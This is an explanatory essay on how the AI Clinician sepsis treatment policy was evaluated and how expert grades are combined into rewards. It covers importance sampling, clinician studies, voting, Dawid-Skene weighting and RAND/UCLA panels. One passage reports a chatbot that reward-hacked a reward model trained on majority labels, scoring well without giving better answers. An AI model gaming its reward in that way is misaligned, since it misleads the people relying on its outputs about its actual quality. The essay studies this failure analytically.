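No hospital had treated patients by the AI Clinician's rule, so the researchers had to estimate its value from records of what doctors did. This is off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles the new policy:

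1. At each step of a patient's record, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would.
2. Multiply these ratios over all the patient's steps to get the patient's weight.
3. Multiply each patient's reward by their weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

If w_i is the weight of patient i and R_i is their reward, then

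estimated value = (Σ w_i R_i) / (Σ w_i).

The AI Clinician recommends a single dose combination in each state, so a patient's weight would fall to zero if the clinician gave a different combination even once. To keep every patient in the calculation, the researchers gave the recommended combination a 99% probability and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24. Each mismatch still divides the weight by 0.99 / (0.01/24), or about 2,400.

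Suppose 100 patients each have three treatment steps, and doctors had a 25% chance of choosing each recorded dose. A patient whose treatment matches the policy at every step has a weight of (0.99/0.25)³, or about 62. A patient with one mismatch has a weight of about 0.026.

| Treatment | Patients | Weight of each | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched at all three steps | 2 | 62 | 100 |
| Matched at two steps | 98 | 0.026 | 0 |

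The new policy's estimated value is (2 × 62 × 100) / (2 × 62 + 98 × 0.026), or about 98. The doctors' value is 2, the plain average over all 100 patients. The whole difference depends on two patients who survived.

Real trajectories are longer, averaging about 14 steps in the Boston data, which makes the problem worse. If doctors matched the recommended combination at 60% of steps, independently each time, fewer than one patient in a thousand would match at all 14. But matches cluster in certain patients, especially those whose treatment hardly changes from one step to the next. Those patients will tend to carry the most weight and are unlikely to be the difficult cases.

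### The objections and the reply

Two papers set out the main arguments. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues criticised the program after building their own version of it. The original team replied point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

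| Objection | Reply | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| A policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors | For that policy, the estimator keeps only the healthiest patients | Statistics |
| The rebuilt program advised no treatment for a patient with very low blood pressure | One patient from a different model proves nothing | Statistics and medicine |
| Four-hour steps hide rapid changes in blood pressure | The steps are coarse, but were a first compromise with the available data | Statistics and medicine |
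| The reward ignores short-term targets such as blood pressure | Better short-term numbers can go with worse survival | Medicine and values |

The two sides also argued about factual questions that were easy to settle. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of patients in the second database had sepsis, which they rightly called absurd. The reply pointed out that this calculation left out more than 900,000 patients with no sign of infection, and that including those patients lowered the figure to about 10%.

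### Why giving no drugs scored so well

In principle, weighted importance sampling should correct for untreated patients being healthier. A very sick patient who received no drugs gets a large weight, because doctors rarely make that choice. This correction fails if hardly any such patients exist, or if the untreated ones were less ill than their recorded measurements suggest. A doctor may withhold treatment because a patient looks well, and the model would then attribute the patient's survival to the lack of drugs.

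The original team argues persuasively that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a no-drug policy, since it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. But the team also concedes that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above experienced doctors. The AI Clinician's advantage over the doctors came from the same estimator, so its high score alone can't show that its policy is good.

Both sides blur the difference between training a policy and evaluating it. Jeter and colleagues argue that importance sampling taught the AI Clinician to avoid treating patients who were likely to die. But the program learned its doses by policy iteration, which doesn't use importance weights. The weights affected its choices only indirectly, when the researchers built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the best lower confidence bound. The original team argues that a bias towards healthy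 patients would have made the program recommend no drugs. That doesn't follow, because an estimator can overestimate a policy's value even if it had almost no effect on how the policy was produced.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) followed the original team's published code, whereas Jeter and colleagues had used a smaller group of patients and one-hour steps. Ji's team used the model to simulate how patients would fare and compared the results with the patients' actual medical notes.

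One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Patients in her clinical state most often received about 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial dose of vasopressor, which doctors had chosen six times out of 632. All six of those patients survived, as did 148 of the 161 who got the common treatment. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶). The model doesn't take sample size into account, so it counted the difference in survival as evidence for the rare treatment.

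The example was not unique. Among the 100 states where doctors chose the policy's recommended action least often, they did so only 1.5% of the time. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended one in 87. These 100 states covered about a quarter of all recorded transitions. This weakens the original team's defence that the program chooses among decisions that doctors commonly make. By the team's own figures, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so in nearly a third of the states they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

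Ji and colleagues also found a flaw that an earlier check had missed. The original team's 2.5 million simulated patients had a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and nearly the right average trajectory length. But those averages can be right even when the model is wrong about individual patients. The original team had ended every record after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome, so a patient who was still critically ill at step 20 appeared to leave intensive care immediately. Fitting the model to these records made it overestimate the chance of leaving at earlier steps. In its simulations, 52.8% of the patients who left intensive care and survived were still on vasopressors in their last step, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

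These findings answer some of the statistical questions by showing that parts of the learned policy rest on very few patients and that the model makes implausible predictions about discharge. They don't show that the policy as a whole would harm patients. Ji and colleagues looked for extreme cases and say that their two patients don't prove anything is fundamentally wrong.

### Low blood pressure and long-term survival

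The patient who troubled Jeter and colleagues had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, the usual target, for much of a 15-hour period. Their rebuilt program recommended no treatment during that time. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, act almost at once, so a reward based only on survival months later may not teach a program to give them when pressure falls. The program also uses four-hour summaries of each patient's data. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the summary may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

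The original team was right that this patient's case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues had trained their program on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it had no examples of patients who did well without one of them. The doctors had also behaved oddly, tolerating a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor, perhaps for a reason missing from the data. Ji and colleagues' closer copy of the AI Clinician had the opposite fault, recommending vasopressors that seemed unnecessary.

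The reply cites trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. These trials are a good reason not to reward normal blood pressure for its own sake, but they don't establish that very low pressure is safe to ignore. The dispute over fluids is also still open, and SCCM's 2026 guidelines allow either a liberal or a restrictive approach.

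Members of the original team partly adopted their critics' suggestion in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them.

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
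| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids for low blood pressure with signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the four situations, though the difference in the third row could be due to chance. Overall, it made 20,079 hazardous decisions and the doctors made 21,489. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced its total to 18,929.

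Doctors left low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, even when "low" meant below 55 mmHg, well under the usual target. Either intensive-care doctors make hazardous decisions in most such situations, or the definition of a hazardous decision leaves out something they knew. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, and suggest that doctors may have accepted low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. A program that follows a written rule can therefore look safer than doctors who had good reason to break it.

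The policy scores in the same paper may mean little. It scores the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and the doctors at 0. If survival was still worth 100 points and death −100, those scores would imply that almost no patients would die under the AI Clinician and half would die under the doctors. But fewer than one in five of the Boston patients in the 2018 paper had died within 90 days.

### What a life is worth in points

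Better data can't settle every part of the argument about rewards. The researchers chose to give points only for survival to 90 days, so disability, discomfort and a patient's own wishes didn't count. They defend survival as the outcome that matters to patients, and for many it is. But the second patient whose records Ji and colleagues examined had advanced lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. The model predicted in every simulation that he would survive, and the reward would have treated his death as a total failure.

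The 30-point penalty also contains a value judgement. If survival and death were still 200 points apart, about seven hazardous decisions counted as much as one death. Festor and colleagues chose 30 by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy. That is a practical way to tune a program, but no doctor or patient had said that one hazardous decision was 15% as bad as dying. Another team could pick a penalty of 10 or 100 and get a different policy from the same records.

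These choices, like a doctor's treatment threshold, depend on how bad one harm is compared with another. Reinforcement learning still requires that judgement, but the developer makes it once for all patients when writing the reward.

### Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's advice

Because the policy scores were unreliable, researchers also asked doctors for their opinions of the recommendations. In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from the same Boston hospital and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician treated four patients on screen, one without the AI and three with it, while thinking aloud. They chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluids and vasopressor.

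The clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. With only 24 decisions in the second group, that difference could easily be chance. In the recordings, seven clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions, two always followed at least part of it, and three either accepted or rejected it entirely. The other 12 negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether the patient responded.

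Their objections resemble those of Jeter and colleagues. Several clinicians wouldn't commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking the patient. One of the AI's fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight participants expected the AI to follow the guidelines and distrusted it when it didn't, although an AI that only repeated the guidelines would add little. Eleven wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help. The AI had no access to such tests, and someone grading a written trajectory usually won't either.

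The study had no correct answers to grade against, so the researchers compared the decisions with several references. For one 63-year-old woman, the AI recommended more fluid and the same vasopressor dose. The doctor who treated her gave more vasopressor and left the fluids unchanged, but most of the senior doctors who assessed her without the AI agreed with the AI, so whether its advice counted as right depended on the reference. Across the four patients, the AI agreed with the treating doctor once and with the majority of senior doctors twice. That majority was a weak reference, because on average fewer than four senior doctors assessed each patient without the AI.

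### Five experts and 88 treatment options

The researchers made a stronger reference for a later experiment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat patients from six difficult written cases, each with 14 to 16 options. The advice came from a newer program than the AI Clinician. It finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, compares death rates after each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. On average, only about eight of the 100 patients would have received any one treatment, so small samples are a problem for this program too.

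Before the experiment, five critical care physicians with 15 to 22 years' experience scored all 88 options without seeing the AI's advice, from 1 (the treatment would most likely harm the patient) to 7 (it would most likely help). If the five scores for an option were within three points of each other, the researchers used the median. Otherwise, the experts discussed the option and agreed on a score. The highest-scoring option or options in each case counted as optimal.

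| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced a clear improvement over none. The 9-point advantage of the single recommendation could be chance (p = 0.077), though physicians who saw it did better than those who saw options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians seem to have used it as a starting point. Of those who saw it, 39% chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 26% of those without advice, and these neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. But the difference between 39% and 26% could also be chance, and the researchers planned this analysis only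 after collecting the data.

The paper gives no kappa or ICC for the five experts, but the share of options they had to discuss gives some idea of how far they agreed. They had to discuss 28 of the 88 options (32%), compared with about 80% if they had scored at random, so they clearly agreed better than chance. However, the disagreements were large. Scores that differ by more than three points on a seven-point scale always include one of 3 or lower and one of 5 or higher. So for nearly a third of the options, at least one expert thought the treatment more likely to harm the patient and at least one thought it more likely to help.

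The discussions centered on three cases. In one, an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia had low blood pressure and was slightly short of breath despite receiving 100% oxygen through a mask. More fluid might raise her blood pressure but harm her lungs, while a vasopressor would avoid the extra fluid but carry its own risks. The experts had the same written facts, so missing information can't fully explain their disagreement, although they may have filled gaps differently.

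The final scores don't show this disagreement. An option that all five experts scored 4 gets the same final score as one they scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the second option wouldn't have gone to discussion. The scores also don't show whether an expert changed their mind during a discussion or deferred to a colleague.

The figure of 31.8% depends heavily on these judgements. The researchers calculated it from the panel's scores, and no group of physicians followed every recommendation. The program made one recommendation per case, so the figure means it picked an optimal treatment in roughly two of the six cases. If the panel had judged one more of the program's recommendations optimal, the figure would have been about 48%, slightly above the unaided physicians' figure. The published interval of 28.8% to 34.5% is far too narrow to allow for that possibility. A second panel of five, scoring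 the same options independently, would show how much the result depends on the choice of experts.

When the researchers broadened the definition of "optimal" to include any treatment with a score of 6 or 7, the comparisons between the groups changed little. The conclusions about the forms of advice are therefore fairly robust, but the comparison between the program and the physicians is less certain.

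### What agreement with clinicians can prove

Unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. Their choices matched the program's recommendation only 8.0% of the time, barely more than the 7% expected from choosing among the options at random. The panel of five experts judged that the program chose a best treatment about a third of the time. These results are compatible because the match rate measures how often physicians chose the recommended treatments, while the panel rated how good those treatments were.

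When clinicians are divided, how often a program agrees with them is a poor guide to the quality of its recommendations. Suppose that 60% of doctors would give fluids first and 40% would start a vasopressor. A program that always recommends fluids will have higher agreement than one that always recommends a vasopressor, even if early vasopressors save more lives. Gad and colleagues found three styles of treatment for the same written sepsis cases, so a program's agreement with clinicians could also depend on which style was most common in the hospital that tested it.

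High agreement can be just as misleading when most decisions are easy. In the records of 6,928 patients, the newer program matched the treating doctors on vasopressors at 90.5% of steps and on fluids at 67.6%. But most patients don't need a vasopressor at most steps. In the 128 units that tested the AI Clinician, patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so a program that never recommended them would have matched the doctors 83% of the time. Patients with several plausible treatments are a better test, and for them the newer program's agreement was lower, at 74.6% for vasopressors and 58.6% for fluids.

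Weighted importance sampling scored the newer program above the treating doctors overall, but slightly below them in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. That shortfall could be chance, but the program's advantage was clearly smaller in these patients than in the rest. This score and the expert panel therefore both suggest that the program is weakest in complex cases. Because the two methods have different faults, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

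In the 2018 study, patients who happened to receive the recommended doses had the lowest death rate, and deaths rose as the actual doses moved further from the recommendations. This is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it appears, because the pattern could arise even if following them had no effect on survival. A very sick patient may receive so much vasopressor that the gap is bound to be large, while a patient who needs none can easily match the recommendation.

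Agreement with clinicians is most useful as a check for bad advice. If all five experts say a treatment would harm the patient, a developer has good reason to block it, and when doctors nearly all choose the same dose, a program that recommends another needs strong evidence. When experts are split, their grades can show which treatments competent doctors would accept, but not which of those treatments keeps more patients alive. In each of the six cases, the panel rated at least three treatments as likely to help. Comparing survival would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the program's advice, and the AI Clinician's developers said the program needed prospective testing before doctors used it.

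## Majority vote and averaging

When the five physicians who scored the 88 sepsis treatments gave similar scores, the researchers used the median as the right answer. Whether or not the grades are close, developers often take the most common grade, the median or the mean and train the reward model on it as if it were true. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models on medical questions, three general practitioners judged the answers and settled uncertain cases by majority vote, following what the paper calls standard medical practice.

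A majority vote can depend on very few people. Philipp and colleagues labelled answers to 3,800 exam questions by simple majority. All ten doctors marked 200 of them, but judging by the workloads, only two doctors marked each of the other 3,600. If those two disagreed, the tenth doctor also voted, so one person's standard decided nearly every dispute outside the shared 200.

### When a vote beats one expert

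Voting works well when graders share a standard and make independent mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers the case of two possible answers. If each of three graders is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p = 0.8, the majority is right 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6% of the time. With five such graders, it is right 94% of the time, and adding more brings the figure as close to 100% as the developer's budget allows. If p is below 0.5, the theorem implies that adding graders makes the majority less accurate. If three graders are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

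An average accuracy of 80% doesn't guarantee this improvement, because some cases mislead most graders. Suppose graders are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the cases and 35% of the time on the rest. Each grader's overall accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time. A very large panel would get nearly all the easy cases right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, for an accuracy of 75%, lower than a single grader's.

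The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer that all the graders are trying to find. If Experts 1 to 3 think fluids should come first and Experts 4 and 5 disagree on principle, the result of the vote reflects how many experts the developer recruited from each school of thought.

### One set of marks, three winners

The five experts' marks for the three sepsis plans were 8, 8, 8, 1, 1 for Plan A (fluids first), 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 for Plan B (early vasopressor), and 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 for Plan C (moderate amounts of both). The best plan depends on how the developer combines them:

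| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of first choices | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Median mark | 8 | 4 | 6 | A |
| Mean mark | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | B |
| Experts giving at least 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | C |

Counting first choices ignores how strongly each expert feels and what they think of the other plans. Plan C gets no votes despite its steady marks. (Pooling all the experts' pairwise comparisons without a vote is different again, and acts like a Borda count, which gives a plan a point each time an expert ranks it above another.)

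The median doesn't depend on how far the other marks are from the middle one. Plan A would have a median of 8 whether Experts 4 and 5 gave it a 1 or a 7. This is useful if the 1s are mistakes, but dangerous if the experts gave them because they thought the plan could kill the patient.

The mean does count the 1s, but using it means assuming that a point is worth the same to every expert. Experts 4 and 5 spread their marks over eight points and the others over four. If the developer halves the spread of Experts 4 and 5 around their average of 5, their marks become 3 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. The means are then 6.0 for A, 5.2 for B and 5.6 for C, so A and B have swapped places. The marks don't show whether Experts 4 and 5 feel more strongly or just use more of the scale.

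A pass mark ignores differences between scores that fall on the same side of it. With a pass mark of 5, the majority passes A by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0, and fails B. If the reward is 1 for a majority pass and 0 otherwise, an agent has no incentive to choose C over A. If the pass mark were lowered to 4, B would pass unanimously.

One alternative is to ignore contested cases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) argues that when two judges strongly disagree, their average reflects neither one's assessment. It measures disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the length of the scale. If the gap is above a threshold, the output receives the average reward of the uncontested outputs for the same task, which neither encourages nor discourages the agent. The gap is 0.7 for Plan A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. With a threshold of 0.4, A and B would both take C's reward, and the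 agent would learn nothing from this patient. This avoids training on a misleading average but leaves the agent without guidance on the decisions that divide experts.

### A treatment plan that nobody wanted

Voting on a sequence one step at a time creates a problem that single answers don't have. Suppose a patient could receive fluids, a vasopressor and a steroid. Three experts each want exactly two of these treatments and think giving all three would be too much.

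| | Fluids | Vasopressor | Steroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert Y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert Z | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each treatment wins by 2 to 1, so the majority's plan is to give all three, which every expert rejects as excessive. If the reward is one point for each step that matches the majority, giving all three earns 3 points and each expert's own plan earns only 2, so the agent would learn to give all three.

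This is a form of the discursive dilemma, a problem in the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions. Each expert's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other, because the majority wants each of the three treatments while the panel unanimously opposes giving them together. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected, no rule that treats all experts alike and all questions alike can produce consistent answers for every combination of consistent opinions.

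Voting on whole plans avoids the contradiction. Each of the three pairs gets one vote and the triple combination gets none, so at least one expert will endorse the winning plan however the developer breaks the tie. But the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of steps that a vote over all of them would usually be too scattered to be informative. Experts can still vote on a few complete trajectories that the agent has produced, or pass or fail each one as a whole.

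It also helps if experts judge each step in light of what the agent has already done. Once the patient has had fluids and a vasopressor, all three experts would refuse the steroid. But the plan then depends on the order of the decisions, because the patient doesn't get whichever treatment comes up last. If the steroid came first and the vasopressor last, the same experts would refuse the vasopressor.

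A similar conflict arose in Pieroh and colleagues' study of pelvic fractures. For one patient, most of the surgeons voted to operate, but fewer than half backed anterior and/or posterior fixation, the operations on offer. A program that followed both votes would choose surgery but no fixation. The researchers left this patient out when they counted the preferred operations.

### Weighting graders by their estimated accuracy

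A simple vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for errors in patient records, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health. A common version works as follows:

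1. Give each case a provisional true grade, usually the majority's.
2. Compare each grader's marks with the provisional grades to estimate how often they mistake one grade for another.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each possible grade is to be the true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that a case's true grade is k is proportional to

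π_k × C₁(k, g₁) × C₂(k, g₂) × …

Here π_k is the share of all cases with true grade k, and C₁(k, g₁) is the probability that grader 1 gives grade g₁ when the true grade is k. Suppose true passes and fails are equally common. If a grader who is right 90% of the time passes a plan, and two who are right 60% of the time fail it, the odds of a true pass are (0.9/0.1) to (0.6/0.4)², or 9 to 2.25. The plan therefore has an 80% probability of being a true pass, even though the graders voted 2 to 1 against it.

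The method works well when some graders are worse than others. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated labels with known answers. With two of the twelve simulated graders usually wrong, and five labels per item, it recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre graders replaced those two, its lead over majority vote fell to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

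The method cannot represent a competent grader who applies a different standard. Suppose the five experts pass or fail 100 plans. They agree on 70, and on the other 30 Experts 4 and 5 vote together against Experts 1 to 3. Measured against the majority, Experts 1 to 3 are 100% accurate, and Experts 4 and 5 are 70% accurate. Even if the developer caps estimated accuracy at 99%, the odds in favour of the majority on a disputed plan are 99³ to (0.7/0.3)², or about 178,000 to 1. The method therefore treats the majority's answer as nearly certain, although the experts split 3–2 between two schools. If the developer had recruited three experts from the other school and two from this one, the same odds would have favoured the opposite answer.

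The formula multiplies the probabilities because it assumes that graders err independently, which a developer can check. If Experts 4 and 5 erred independently, each on 30% of plans, they would both be wrong on about nine plans in 100, but here they dissent together on 30. Dissenters who keep agreeing with one another probably share a standard, or at least a misunderstanding. This check can't reveal a school of thought with only one member on the panel, but asking that person to regrade some cases can show whether they are consistent.

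Another safeguard is to estimate error rates from trusted answers instead of the majority's answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to start the procedure for two automated classifiers. But when schools of thought disagree, whoever writes the trusted answers has to choose between them.

### When dissent counts as evidence for the other side

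Newer methods estimate graders' reliability from comparisons, and some give a dissenting expert less than no weight. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, model the probability that grader s prefers output w to output l as

P(w over l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_s(r_w − r_l))).

The r terms are the outputs' true rewards. The grader's competence, β_s, is 1 for an ideal grader, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for an adversary who tends to choose the worse output. The method is meant for crowdworkers, some of whom click through tasks for the money, and these categories are reasonable for them. But an expert from a minority school of thought would look like an adversary in every case where the schools conflict.

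Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* to learn a reward from comparisons of trajectories. Their program gives each expert a trust value and reverses the expert's preferences if that value is negative. In simulations with three reliable experts and one adversary, the program found the correct reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it learned the reverse of the correct reward every time. The researchers describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

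Experts 4 and 5 rank the three sepsis plans in the reverse order of the other experts. Based on those rankings alone, the program would probably treat them as adversaries and count their preference for early vasopressors as further evidence for fluids. In practice, schools of thought agree on many cases, so a minority would more likely get a low positive trust value. Even so, a method designed to resist sabotage can train an agent against the advice of competent specialists.

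### Eleven intensive-care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a separate model is trained on each expert's grades. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently rated 60 hourly snapshots of intensive-care patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot included the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, oxygen supply, and doses of two drugs that support the circulation. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each consultant's ratings.

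They ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less on the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.17) than on those who died (0.27).

To see which labels were best to train on, the researchers counted an A as correct for patients who left alive and an E as correct for those who died. They always counted B, C and D as wrong. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on micro-averaged F1, which here equals the share of correct answers.

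The researchers also measured how learnable each consultant's ratings were by training a model on some of them and testing whether it could predict the rest. These learnability scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 got 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all the models trained on a single consultant's ratings. The researchers conclude that developers should check learnability before seeking a consensus.

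The gap between 0.254 and 0.438 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Both votes scored below the 0.50 that a model would have got by rating every patient A. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, not whether they would leave or die within the hour, and the scoring favoured frequent use of A and E. The paper names three consultants as highly learnable, and the models of two of them gave the most correct As. The selected group may therefore have scored higher partly because of how its members used the scale.

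A second test supports this suspicion. The researchers combined predictions from each patient's last five hours and, in one version, counted a patient as leaving alive if the average was no higher than the middle of the scale. In that version, the selected vote did only slightly better than the full vote. Learnability correlated negatively with performance on the Bern records (−0.51), so models of the more learnable consultants tended to do worse.

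Checking learnability has one advantage over Dawid and Skene's method. It compares experts with themselves instead of with the majority, so a consistent member of a minority school would pass. But a consultant who rated every patient C would also pass, and one who weighed the six measurements in a subtle way might fail, especially with only 60 examples to learn from. The check also doesn't settle disagreements between the experts who pass it. The models trained on two of the three highly learnable consultants agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and that even the selective vote can erase them.

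### Training an agent on majority labels

The Glasgow models sorted patients into categories but did not choose treatments. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent experiment on rewards, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained reward models on general chatbot comparisons that had divided the judges, using either the majority's choice or the share of votes for each answer. Neither method was consistently more accurate. On one dataset, majority labels gave 75.9% accuracy on one benchmark, against 71.7% for vote shares, but 57.1% against 59.3% on another.

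The difference was clearer when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot. With the reward model trained on majority labels, the chatbot's quality soon declined. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds ways to score well without giving better answers. A plausible reason is that a majority label treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Under the usual formula for comparisons, a 3–2 vote, or 60% preference, corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A majority label instead pushes the gap as wide as training allows, so the chatbot is strongly rewarded for qualities that only a slim majority preferred. However, another reward model judged the chatbot's quality, and the comparisons didn't come from specialists.

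In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) shows how much the labels used to compute rewards can matter, though its labels didn't come from votes. The researchers trained two copies of the same language model, one with rewards based on a benchmark's original labels and the other with rewards based on recomputed labels. On 50 cases that doctors had labelled, the first copy averaged 38.4% in the last phase of training and the second averaged 51.9%. The published intervals are about three percentage points wide, which is too narrow to include the uncertainty from sampling only 50 cases.

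Neither experiment shows how an agent would perform after training on a specialist panel's majority grades. Testing such an agent against the same panel's majority would favour it over agents trained on grades combined in other ways. A fair comparison would need patient outcomes, or a second panel whose members come from more than one school.

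## Adjudication

In adjudication, another expert or the graders themselves examine the reasons for a disagreement and then settle it. Voting ignores those reasons, so a grade based on a misread dose counts as much as one based on a considered objection. Adjudication works well when the disagreement comes from a slip or a missing fact. When the experts hold different standards, it can still produce a single grade, but that grade may depend more on who is on the panel than on the agent's trajectory.

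### A third expert, a meeting or anonymous rounds

The cheapest form uses a third expert:

1. Two experts grade each trajectory alone and write down their reasons.
2. If their grades match, the developer accepts the grade.
3. If not, a third expert, often a more senior one, reads the trajectory and both sets of reasons and decides.

Suppose two experts grade each case pass or fail, a third grades the cases on which they differ, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time. The final grade is then right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three, but the third expert has to grade only 32% of the cases. If the third expert is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95, or 94.4%. Even a perfect third expert couldn't raise it above 96%, because the first two experts agree on the wrong grade in the other 4% of cases, and the third never sees those.

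Experts who adjudicate by live discussion first grade alone, then meet and go through the disputed cases until they agree. They can point to evidence and answer each other's arguments, but they may also defer to whoever is senior.

Anonymous rounds are meant to let experts consider each other's arguments without being swayed by the status of whoever made them. RAND, a US research institute, developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts send their grades and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates a summary without names. The experts then grade again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the grades stop changing much.

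The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method combines private ratings with a meeting. A panel, usually of nine doctors, receives a review of the research and a long list of scenarios, each describing one kind of patient. Each doctor privately rates a treatment for every scenario from 1 (the risks far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the risks). The panel then meets to discuss the scenarios its members disagreed on, and afterwards each doctor rates every scenario again in private, with no requirement to agree.

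### When a RAND/UCLA panel counts as divided

The median of the final ratings gives the verdict: 7 to 9 means appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 1 to 3 inappropriate. A verdict of appropriate or inappropriate stands only if the panel isn't in disagreement. For panels of eight to ten, the usual rule declares disagreement when

at least three ratings fall in 1–3 and at least three fall in 7–9.

If nine doctors give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8 but the panel is in disagreement. If the third doctor had given a 4 instead of a 3, the treatment would count as appropriate. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a paper on running expert panels, RAND has also used stricter rules, which count a panel as divided if a single rating falls in each of the two outer regions, or if one member gives a 1 and another a 9. A developer should choose the rule before seeing any ratings.

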